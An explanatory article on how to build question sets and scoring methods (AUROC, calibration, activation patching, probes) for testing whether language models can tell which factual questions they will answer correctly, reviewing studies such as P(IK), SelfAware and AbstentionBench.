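# Designing question sets that test whether language models know what they know

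## What the test measures and what its questions must do

A language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. It nearly always answers a factual question, and its wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones. A model has self-knowledge of a fact if it can tell, without anyone correcting it, whether it will answer a question about that fact correctly. The term as used here does not cover what a model knows about its name, maker or training. Researchers want to measure self-knowledge because a model that recognised its own gaps could decline to answer or look the fact up. They also have a scientific interest in finding what inside the network carries this ability, if it exists. Both projects depend heavily on which questions the researcher asks.

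### One question, asked twice

Tarija is a city in southern Bolivia, near the Argentine border. Suppose a researcher asks a model which country Tarija is in and records the answer. In a fresh conversation, where the model can't see that answer, the researcher asks whether it can name the country Tarija is in, yes or no. The first answer is either right or wrong. The second is the model's self-assessment, in which it claims either to know or not to know, so there are four possible outcomes.

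| | Claims to know | Claims not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "Bolivia" (right) | match | mismatch |
| Answers "Argentina" (wrong) | mismatch | match |

The two matches count in favour of self-knowledge, and the mismatches count against it. The mismatches do different kinds of harm. A model that claims to know and then answers "Argentina" misleads its user, while a model that says it doesn't know a fact it does know is only less useful than it could be.

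A single match is almost no evidence of self-knowledge. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and claims to know all 100 answers scores 90 matches, but it has shown no self-knowledge, because it would have made the same claims whatever it knew. Self-knowledge appears as a difference between the rows of the table: the model claims to know more often on the questions it gets right than on the questions it gets wrong.

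Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the same grid in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*. They call the two matches known knowns and known unknowns. An unknown known is a question that the model can answer but says it cannot, and an unknown unknown is one that it gets wrong while claiming to know the answer. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, on trivia questions and found that it hardly ever admitted ignorance, so nearly all of its errors were unknown unknowns. They then trained it to decline any question that it had not answered correctly in all of ten attempts. After training, up to 78.96 per cent of the test questions were matches, but with the simplest version of the training the model also began to decline questions that it could have answered. The percentage of matches does not show this trade-off, which is a good reason to report all four counts.

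### Facts, labels and scores

The fact about Tarija has three parts: a subject (Tarija), a relation (lies in the country) and an answer (Bolivia). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) uses the same division but calls the answer the "attribute". A template is a fixed wording with a gap for the subject, such as "Which country does ___ lie in?". Filling one template with the names of a thousand towns produces a thousand questions that differ only in the name.

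In the baseline test, the model only answers the factual questions. Researchers usually repeat this test because a model that picks its words partly at random may answer "Bolivia" on one run and "Argentina" on the next. Questions that the model reliably answers correctly are called known items, and the rest are unknown items. These labels depend on the model as well as the question, so the question about Tarija may be a known item for a large model and an unknown item for a smaller model from the same family.

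A yes-or-no claim is a coarse measurement, so many tests ask for a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent instead. Calibration and AUROC measure different properties of these confidences. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. When a well-calibrated model states 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent of those answers are right. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidences. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains it in medical diagnosis as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient receives a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For self-knowledge, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.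 A score of 1 means that every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Two models can be equally accurate but differ widely in how well their confidence tracks which answers are right. Suppose both give the same answers to five questions, three right and two wrong, but with different confidences.

| Town | Answer given | Right? | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
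|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | France | yes | 60% | 99% |
| Gweru | Zimbabwe | yes | 60% | 98% |
| Tarija | Bolivia | yes | 60% | 96% |
| Maradi | Nigeria | no (Niger) | 60% | 97% |
| Osh | Uzbekistan | no (Kyrgyzstan) | 60% | 95% |

Model A gives every answer 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent right, so it is perfectly calibrated on this set. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and a tie counts as half. Model B also gets 60 per cent right, but its average confidence is 97 per cent, so it is very overconfident. But its three right and two wrong answers make six pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them (the exception is Tarija against Maradi). Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

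Model A's confidence reflects, at best, roughly how accurate it is at geography overall. Model B's confidence partly distinguishes the towns it gets wrong from those it gets right, which is much closer to self-knowledge as defined above. AUROC is therefore the more useful measure here, though calibration matters to anyone acting on the stated confidence. Other scoring measures combine the two or correct for how hard the questions are.

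### Three terms for work on the internals

For each token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from these activations. In *SCIURus*, a typical example, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) had each model answer every question 32 times, stored the last-layer activations at the final token of the question, and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from those activations alone. If the model answers a question correctly 47 per cent of the time, the probe should output 0.47. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

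Activation patching, also called causal tracing, tests for use. It takes three runs. In the clean run the model receives the question about Tarija as it stands, and the researcher saves the activations. In the corrupted run the researcher spoils the subject, for instance by replacing the numbers that represent "Tarija" with zeros, and the probability of "Bolivia" drops. The third run repeats the corrupted one, except that the researcher copies the saved activations back in at a single place, one layer and one token. If the probability of "Bolivia" recovers, that place carries something that the answer depends on. The recovery is easiest to read as a fraction:

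(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the probability is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after patching, the patch has restored half of the effect. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from clean to corrupted finds activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching from corrupted to clean finds those necessary to maintain it.

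The method has worked well on simple facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) reports traces for 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject's name usually had a decisive effect, although some names were exceptions.

### P(True) and P(IK)

The modern form of the test goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They studied four of the company's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and asked them two different questions.

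P(True) is the probability that a model gives to its own proposed answer being correct. To measure it, researchers have the model answer a question, then show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability it assigns to "(A)". They did this for trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming tasks and a test of guessing the missing last word of a passage. In the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50 per cent were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50 per cent whatever the answer. Adding twenty worked examples mostly fixed this, and improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On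 the short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped.

P(True) measures self-knowledge only in part, as Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge. The model judges whether a statement about the world is correct, and it has no reliable way to tell that it wrote the statement. It could therefore do well just by being reasonably good at checking facts.

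P(IK), for "probability that I know", is the model's predicted chance of answering a question correctly, based on the question alone, without a proposed answer. The researchers added an extra output to the network for this prediction and trained the whole network to make it. They sampled 30 answers to every question in TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so that the network learned to predict the proportion of right answers. For the AUROC scores, they counted a question as known when more than half of the 30 answers were right.

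P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia questions held out of training, with an AUROC of 0.864. Generalizing to other kinds of question was a harder test. The table gives the largest model's AUROC on each task after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and programming. Neither training set included the word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
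|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.853 |

Every figure in the middle column is above 0.5, so there is some transfer to new tasks. But the figures for three of the four new tasks are well below the trivia score, and calibration on new tasks was often poor, mostly because the model was underconfident. On the missing-word task, it gave uniformly low values. The high figure for arithmetic is also somewhat suspect, because the problems ranged from "4 plus 9" to sums of five-digit numbers and products of three-digit numbers, and anyone can tell which of those are harder without knowing anything about the model. P(IK) in general may also track the difficulty of the question rather than what the particular model knows, and a comparison of two differently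 trained models gave only slight evidence against this.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the model specifically to produce P(IK) through an extra output. They also tried having the model state in words how confident it was that it could answer, but saw no major gains on new tasks in early experiments and continued with the extra output. Their P(IK) results therefore show that a network can learn to predict its own errors, but not that an ordinary model already reports them. P(IK) also depends on the prompt. For an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18 per cent. It rose to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. This is sensible behaviour, but it means that P(IK) reflects whether the model can find the answer in either its stored knowledge or the prompt. A test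 of stored knowledge must therefore leave such source material out of the prompt.

In the multiple-choice part of the study, models with further training on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but one fixed rescaling of their probabilities largely corrected this on three different tests. When a question has two options, such a rescaling leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. A researcher can therefore improve calibration without the model getting any better at recognizing which of its answers are wrong.

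Those models are four years old, and the field has grown considerably since. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey research on metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own cognitive processes. They call the findings on awareness of knowledge limits "generally mixed", since some studies report that models lack it and others that they have it, often to a lesser degree than people. They conclude that language models are "not yet capable of robust metacognition", though training and prompting can improve particular skills. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), one of the more favourable studies, reports that recent models have a real but limited metacognitive ability that depends heavily on context.

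### The design conflict

Some of this disagreement surely comes from the models and the scoring, but some may come from the questions, which must meet two conflicting requirements. They must be hard enough that the model gets some wrong, because a set it answers perfectly cannot test self-knowledge. They must also be simple enough that researchers can trace how the network processes them.

The model must get some questions wrong because AUROC is calculated from pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If it answers all 100 questions correctly, there are no such pairs and the score is undefined. If it gets 97 right and 3 wrong, there are 291 pairs, but each wrong answer appears in a third of them, so one unusual confidence value can shift the score by as much as 0.33. With 50 right and 50 wrong, a single answer can shift the score by at most 0.02.

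Simple questions can produce too few errors to analyse. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) includes a set of 32 easy facts, such as capital cities and basic geography. The largest of the seven models in the study answered 31 of them correctly (97 per cent), leaving only one error. The paper draws no quantitative conclusions from the set because it is too small. The same model answered 61 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA.

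TriviaQA questions are hard to use in patching experiments. One example is "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" A model might fail because it has not stored the date, confuses the American premiere with the London one, or mixes up two musicals. There is no single name to change in the corrupted run, since the composer, the country and the date all help to identify the answer. The next question in the collection has a different structure, so the researcher cannot line up the two sets of activations and average them. The output can also be a problem, because patching usually relies on the probability of one particular next token. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that this readout suits narrow prediction tasks better than broad behaviours such as following instructions.

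Researchers who trace facts have often avoided the conflict by leaving out the questions that models get wrong. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) started with 21,835 questions from templates such as "What is the capital of ___?" and kept only those that the model answered correctly, which left 13,564 for a Gemma model and 16,936 for a Llama model. This was reasonable because the study needed facts that the models already held, but a test of self-knowledge needs the discarded questions, 8,271 for Gemma and 4,899 for Llama. Teplica and colleagues, who study uncertainty itself, also left confidently wrong answers out of their tracing analysis. The fraction given earlier shows why, since a patch has nothing to restore if the clean run gives the right answer almost no probability.

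In the same Gemma and Llama figures, plain template questions produced errors on roughly 38 per cent of the items for one model and 22 per cent for the other, so a simple form does not guarantee an easy question. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) describes PopQA, a collection of about 14,000 questions that records how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page. Models typically recall facts about the less popular subjects worse. A designer can therefore make a question harder by replacing its subject with a less popular one and keeping the rest of the wording.

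A set that serves both purposes has to meet these criteria:

- Each question has exactly one correct answer, and that answer is stable over time.
- All questions follow one template, with one subject, one relation and one answer.
- The answer is short enough to read from the model's next token or two.
- The model under test gets a substantial share of the questions right and a substantial share wrong.
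- Repeated baseline tests give a question the same label.
- A lucky guess is unlikely to be right.
- Nothing in the prompt supplies the answer.
- Known and unknown items look alike to a reader who has no access to the model.
- Each question has a partner of the same length that differs only in its subject.
- Both groups, known and unknown, are large enough for a stable score.

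## Questions without an answer and questions the model cannot answer

The quickest way to find questions that a model cannot answer is to use questions that nobody could answer. They need no baseline test, and the same list works for every model. But recognising that a question has no answer is a different skill from recognising a gap in one's own knowledge, so a model can score well on these questions even if it cannot recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

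Researchers have used four kinds of question as unknowns.

| Kind | Geographic example | Good reply | Who lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can answer it | How many people will live in Tarija in 2150? | Nobody can say | Everyone |
| Invented subject | Which country does Quenstrabo lie in? | I know of no such place | Everyone |
| False premise | Which is Bolivia's busiest port on the Pacific? | Bolivia has no coast | Everyone |
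| Ordinary question | Which country does Osh lie in? | I don't know | This model, perhaps not the next |

The categories overlap slightly. The question about Quenstrabo also has a false premise, because it assumes the town exists. It is still worth keeping in a separate category because the strange name is a clue, whereas every model has seen the name "Bolivia" many times in training.

Only an ordinary question has an answer that the model could have known. Osh is in Kyrgyzstan, for example. If a model answers "Uzbekistan", either its training never supplied the fact or the model cannot reliably produce it. *Know More, Know Clearer* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction by sampling several answers to each question. It classes a question as "mastered" when the answers are stable and the model is confident, "missing" when the answers are erratic and very uncertain, and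 "confused" when the model seems to have partial knowledge. The method infers these classes from the model's behaviour, so it cannot prove that the training text lacked the fact.

### SelfAware

The best-known set of questions that nobody can answer is SelfAware. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each candidate independently. The researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable, then added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing collections, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

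In a random sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 27 were matters of personal preference, 25 lacked a scientific consensus, 23 were philosophical, 15 were about an imagined future and 10 were sums with too many unknown quantities. One of the questions was what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050.

A reply counts as uncertain if any part of it closely resembles a sentence from a stock of expressions of uncertainty. The score is F1, which rewards a model for declining unanswerable questions (hits) and penalises it for answering them (misses) or for declining answerable ones (false alarms):

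F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

GPT-4, the best of the 20 models in the study, scored 75.47 per cent on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93 per cent on a sample of the same size. A model that declined every question in the full set would score 46.9 per cent.

Yin and colleagues use "self-knowledge" to mean the ability to identify unanswerable questions. Their labels are the same for every model. They reasoned that Wikipedia contains the answers to the answerable questions and that a model trained on Wikipedia plausibly knows them, yet GPT-4 answered only 42.64 per cent of those questions correctly. When a model does not know the answer to an answerable question, a confident wrong answer does not lower its F1 score, but an honest "I don't know" counts as a false alarm. The score therefore penalises admissions of ignorance that a test of self-knowledge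 ought to reward.

A model can also do well by recognising a type of question. Someone who knows nothing about transport or the model can still see that a question about transport in 2050 is speculative. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of the SelfAware questions, without using a language model. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87.

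Wagner also tested more directly whether the two skills coincide, using five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, Wagner trained a probe to separate questions the model had answered correctly from unanswerable ones, leaving out those the model had answered wrongly. The probe then grouped the omitted questions with the correctly answered ones, whereas a probe that detected whether the model knew the answer should have grouped them with the unanswerable ones. It separated wrongly answered from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but correctly answered from wrongly answered questions with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70.

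The models' confidence in their own answers showed roughly the reverse. Its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.84 for separating right answers from wrong ones, but only 0.54 to 0.67 for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The models are small, and the probe test had only 36 to 54 wrong answers from each, but the pattern was the same in all five. So a good score on SelfAware is weak evidence that a model can tell which ordinary facts it has learned.

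Researchers still use SelfAware to test whether models know what they know. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) trained two models to judge more consistently which tasks they could do, then tested them on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable SelfAware questions. F1 rose from 56.12 to 63.10 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 62.17 to 68.29 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. If F1 treats unanswerable questions as the ones to detect, as in the original study, a model that declined every question in this balanced sample would score 66.7 per cent. After training, Llama was still below that figure and Qwen was only 1.6 points above it.

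### AbstentionBench and later sets

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six groups: questions whose answer nobody knows, false premises, subjective questions, questions that lack necessary context, questions with unclear intent, and questions whose answer has changed since the model's training. They made some of the questions by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, meaning that the reply declined to give a definite answer. Its judgements matched those of human annotators on 88 per cent of a sample.

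Across 20 models, performance ranged from nearly perfect on a dataset of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a dataset of medical conversations. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

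AbstentionBench tested models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well behind the frontier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The benchmark's design matters more here. None of its six groups consists of questions about ordinary facts that a particular model failed to learn. Questions with outdated answers come closest, because their labels depend on when the model's training ended.

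In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with a partial reward for replying "I don't know". They then ran one of the models on up to 500 questions from each of AbstentionBench's 20 datasets. The effect of asking the model to be more or less cautious varied across datasets. This variation would be expected if the datasets measure several different skills, and it is a reason to distrust their average.

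*PhantomBench* (2026) asks about terms and entities that do not exist. Models made something up in 33.4 per cent of cases when the question asked what the invented thing meant, but in 16.2 per cent when it asked whether the thing existed. The rate ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. However, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of Llama's advantage may come from abstaining more often in general.

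*KGHaluBench* (2026) uses questions about real entities. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 38.80 per cent of replies fitted the entity's description, but Llama made things up in 30.00 per cent of cases and Gemma in 58.67 per cent, mostly because Llama abstained more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. An abstention rate does not show how many of those they would have answered correctly, so a self-knowledge test needs a separate baseline.

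Questions with false premises also test factual knowledge. To reject the question about Bolivia's Pacific port, a model must know that Bolivia has no coast, so a model that fails may just lack that fact. Wagner examined such questions in CREPE, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE rest on a false premise. The word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.59 there, so the wording was a much weaker clue than in SelfAware. Asking the models directly whether the premise was false worked slightly better for four of them, with scores of 0.64 to 0.67, and worse for the fifth, which scored 0.43.

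Telling a model to look for false premises mostly made it object more often to premises in general. When instructed to point out any false assumption, Llama-3.1-8B objected to 74 per cent of the false premises but also to 57 per cent of the sound ones. For example, it wrongly claimed that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

### Planting facts in a model

With ordinary questions, the researcher has to infer from the model's answers what it has learned. The researcher can instead invent facts, train the model on a chosen subset, and test it on all of them. Questions about an invented subject are then no longer unanswerable, because the model has had a chance to learn about it.

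In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight short entries containing random details such as "Time: Morning". They trained models on all the entries as separate documents. The training data also included examples of the task, each an instruction to recall all of one person's entries in order, followed by the correct response. They then tested the models with the same instruction for other diarists, whose entries had appeared in training only as separate documents.

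A response counted as correct only if it contained the right number of entries and every detail was right. The model therefore had to stop after the last entry it had learned, even though no single document gave the total. Training models on the entries first and the task afterwards had failed because they forgot the entries.

The study used three families of open models, OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5, none much larger than 3 billion parameters. With 8,000 diarists, the smaller OPT and Pythia models produced a seemingly random number of entries, and the larger ones increasingly produced the right number. Flan-T5 models of every size still produced a random number, and showed the same improvement with size only when the researchers raised the number of diarists to 32,000. The models did no worse on diarists with many entries than on those with few.

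For comparison, the researchers merged each person's entries into one document. All the models then did much better, and Flan-T5 was nearly perfect. Flan-T5 could memorise the facts well enough, so its difficulty was evidently in gathering them from several documents.

Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models know how much they know about a topic. This is indirect evidence of self-knowledge in the sense used here, because the models never had to say whether they could recall an entry, and every diarist in the test had at least one. A model might stop when no further entry is probable enough, without separately judging what it knows. The design would test self-knowledge much more directly if it included diarists whose names appear in the training data but whose entries do not, and if the model were asked beforehand whether it could recall an entry.

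In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model to judge whether it knew the answer to a question. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on half of FictionalQA, a set of question-and-answer pairs about invented events, and its accuracy rose from 1.45 to 51.64 per cent. They then trained it on real trivia to claim knowledge only when it could answer. To do this, they made many randomly altered copies of the model and moved it towards the copies whose claims of knowledge best matched their answers.

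Park and colleagues' main score measures how much more readily the model claims to know when its answer is right than when it is wrong. A score of 0 is chance, and about 1 is moderate ability. On the invented material, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the model uses its newly stored knowledge and does not just react to familiar terms.

The 0.65 result is less secure than it looks. The share of matches between claims and answers fell from 53.92 to 48.97 per cent. At the final accuracy of 51.09 per cent, a model that always denied knowing the answer would score almost the same, 48.91 per cent. The trained model therefore seems to have claimed knowledge very rarely, so the result may rest on a handful of claims. It may also still reflect familiarity with the questions. The model had seen half of them in training and answered about half correctly. If these were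 largely the same questions, it could beat chance just by recognising the ones it had seen.

A researcher could run a better-controlled version by inventing 1,000 towns and training one copy of a model on the countries of the first 500 and the rivers of the other 500. A second copy would learn the reverse. Every name would be equally familiar to both copies, but only one copy would have been taught the answer to each question about a country. The wording of the question or the look of the name therefore could not explain a difference in what the copies claim to know. Real facts rarely allow this comparison, because nobody can choose what a finished model learned.

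Planting facts makes the test less realistic. A model normally learns the location of Osh from many texts that mention it for different reasons, over a long training run. A planted fact is learned in a short burst of extra training, often in one fixed wording, and the model may store it differently. The extra training also changes the model, so the researcher is studying an altered copy. Finally, planting a fact requires the ability to train the model, which researchers can't do with most commercial systems except through whatever training service the makers offer.

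### What belongs in the main set, and what belongs beside it

Which kind of unknown to use depends on the purpose. A test of how an assistant will handle the public's questions should include unanswerable questions and false premises, since people ask both. To measure self-knowledge, researchers should use ordinary questions as the main set and run a baseline test on each model to find which ones it knows. The same set suits studies of a model's internals, where researchers can follow up with planted facts to check that a signal depends on what the model has learned.

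It is tempting to skip the baseline test and treat obscure subjects as unknown. In a second experiment, Wagner classed the capitals of countries such as Nauru and Comoros as unknown because those countries are not prominent, and counted any answer as an error, even a correct one. That measures whether a model declines questions about obscure countries. (Nauru is a doubtful choice in any case, because it has no official capital and the question has a false premise.)

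Unanswerable and invented items are still worth including, as a separate block with its own score, because their labels are certain. An ordinary question may be wrongly labeled unknown because the model missed it in a bad run, but Quenstrabo is an invented town, so no answer naming its country can be right. This makes the block a useful check on the test itself. If a model claims to know where every invented town is, it may have misunderstood the instructions or have a strong habit of saying yes. Its failure on the ordinary questions is then weak evidence about its ability to detect what it knows.

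A model that declines questions about invented towns but claims to know every real town, including those it gets wrong, is probably reacting to unfamiliar names, for which networks appear to have an internal signal. Without the invented towns, the researcher could not tell this model from one that never declines.

The scores have to stay separate because pooling them can make a model appear to have self-knowledge it lacks. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about real towns correctly and 100 wrongly, and its confidence does not distinguish the two groups, so its AUROC is 0.5. Now add 100 questions about invented towns, count the model's answers to them as wrong, and suppose they all receive lower confidence than any answer about a real town. Half of the pairs of right and wrong answers now involve an invented town, and the model's confidence ranks all of those pairs correctly. The pooled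 AUROC is 0.75, though the model is no better at telling which real towns it knows.

The invented items should use the same template as the real ones and names of similar length and style, and the designer should check that no real place has the invented name. Wording also matters, as the *PhantomBench* figures suggest. "Which country does Quenstrabo lie in?" implies that the town is real, while "Is there a town called Quenstrabo?" invites doubt, so only the first belongs in a block that will be compared with ordinary questions.

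## Making questions simple enough to trace inside the model

A factual question can be easy to understand but hard to trace through a network. Activation patching works well only if positions match between the two runs and a single number can capture the output. Most of the rules for simple questions follow from these two requirements and are easiest to see in a single patch.

### A patch on two prompts

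Take two prompts from the same template, each of which the model has to continue:

- Lyon lies in the country of
- Kyoto lies in the country of

A model that knows both facts continues the Lyon prompt with "France" and the Kyoto prompt with "Japan". If each city's name is a single token, both prompts have six tokens, with the name at position 1 and "of" at position 6.

The researcher runs the Kyoto prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Lyon prompt but replaces the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. The rest of the run continues normally. If the model now answers "Japan", the copied activations carried something that determines the country.

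Using a second city, instead of blanking out the name with zeros as in the Tarija example, means the network only receives activations that a real input would produce. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside networks, gives this as the usual argument for patching between real inputs.

Researchers often measure the result using logits, the raw scores a network gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Here, the measure is the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Japan". The figures below are invented for a model with 32 layers, but the pattern is typical of facts a model knows well.

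| Activations overwritten | "France" minus "Japan" | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.0 | 0% |
| "Lyon", layer 5 | −5.0 | 92% |
| "country", layer 5 | +6.0 | 0% |
| "of", layer 5 | +6.0 | 0% |
| "Lyon", layer 28 | +5.0 | 8% |
| "of", layer 28 | −5.4 | 95% |

The unpatched Kyoto prompt scores −6.0, so the full effect is 12 points. Patching the name at layer 5 moves the score by 11 points, or 92 per cent of the full effect. By layer 28, patching the name hardly matters, because the information has already reached the last position. Overwriting the name at the very first layer amounts to typing a different city, so that result would be trivial, and the useful finding is where the information goes afterwards.

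### What the patch needs from the questions

The two prompts must share a template so that the copied activations go into the equivalent position. If the other prompt were "The country that Kyoto lies in is", position 1 would hold "The" and the patch would be meaningless. A shared template also lets the researcher average the results at each position over hundreds of cities.

Names complicate this because a model may split "Tarija" into two or three tokens. The researcher can pair it with a name that splits into the same number of tokens, or align the names at their last token, where earlier tracing work usually found the decisive effect. Mueller and colleagues avoided the problem in one task by using only personal names that are a single token for every model in their study.

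Putting the subject first also helps. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a word depend only on that word and the words before it. In "Lyon lies in the country of", the activations at "Lyon" are the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the country or the river. In "Which country does Lyon lie in?", the word "country" comes before the name, so it can affect the activations there.

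The prompts should differ only in the subject, or the researcher cannot tell which difference caused the effect. The choice of partner matters too. Swapping Lyon for Kyoto changes the country, the continent and the language, so a patch that produces "Japan" might have carried any of them. Munich would keep the continent the same, but Nice would be useless because it is also in France. Mueller and colleagues argue that the alternative input largely defines the task under study, so they fix every item's partner in advance.

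Each question should depend on one fact and have a short answer, ideally a single token. The model should also answer immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the word "France" may appear there, and the model can then copy it. Patching at the city's name after that point might have no effect, even though the answer originally came from the name. The reasoning will also differ in length and wording from city to city, so the positions will no longer match.

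Researchers need many subjects for each relation because single traces vary a lot. They also need to set some subjects aside to check that a finding holds for new ones.

Finally, the model's weights must be open, because a researcher can't patch a commercial model through an interface that only returns text. Mueller and colleagues used four open-weight models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to a Llama model with 8 billion. Much of the evidence about how models recall facts therefore comes from models that are small and old by current standards, and some of it may not apply to larger ones.

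### Two-step questions and long answers

If the prompt is changed to "The currency of the country where Lyon lies is the", the correct continuation is "euro", and for Kyoto it is "yen". This seemingly small change spoils the patch in several ways.

If the researcher overwrites "Lyon" with "Kyoto" and the answer changes to "yen", the model may have looked up Japan and then its currency, or it may have a direct association between Kyoto and yen. The output is the same in both cases. If the researcher used "Munich" instead, the patch could switch the country from France to Germany inside the network, but the answer would still be "euro" and the score would not reflect the switch.

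Errors become ambiguous as well. A model that answers "franc" may have placed Lyon in Switzerland, or it may have placed Lyon in France and recalled the currency used there before the euro. If the model had predicted that it could answer, the error doesn't show which of the two facts it lacked.

Long answers are harder to trace even when the question has only one step. The prompts for Leeds and Dallas should continue with "the United Kingdom" and "the United States". The first two words are identical, so a patch could change the country without affecting the next token. The researcher could read the third word instead, but by then the model is also responding to the words "the United", which it has just written.

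Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, used Llama 2 models that split many names into pieces, so they counted an answer as correct if it had more than three characters and matched the start of the right one. They accepted "Bed" for Bedford, apparently because the space before the word counts as a character. This kind of rule is risky for countries. If a model splits "Nigeria" into "Niger" and "ia", a researcher who reads only the first piece cannot tell Nigeria from Niger, and confusing the two is exactly the mistake a model might make about Maradi.

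Splitting affects arithmetic too. Mueller and colleagues left two of their models out of one arithmetic comparison because those models treat each digit as a separate token.

### Why wrong answers are hard to trace

Suppose a model answers "Nigeria" for Maradi with probability 0.95 and gives the correct answer, "Niger", only 0.002. When the researcher blanks out the name, the probability of "Niger" drops to 0.001. A patch then raises it to 0.0015. By the restored-fraction formula, the patch has recovered half of the effect, but the probability rose by only 0.0005, which could easily be noise. If blanking out the name had instead raised the probability to 0.003, the fraction would have a negative denominator and no sensible interpretation.

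When Saynova and colleagues traced answers with low probabilities, some of the fractions came out above 1 or below −1, so they set those values to 1 or −1. If the effects are left as raw probabilities instead, items with high probabilities dominate the average.

The researcher can trace the wrong answer instead. If blanking out the name lowers the probability of "Nigeria" from 0.95 to 0.10, the drop is large enough that patching can show which activations produced the mistake. But patching does not show why the model failed to produce "Niger". The network may not store the fact, or it may store the fact but associate the name more strongly with Nigeria.

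This is less of an obstacle for studying self-knowledge than for studying recall. When a model says whether it can answer, the researcher can trace the probability of "yes" or "no", which may be high whether or not the model knows the country. The researcher still needs the wrong answers for comparison, but doesn't have to restore the missing fact.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

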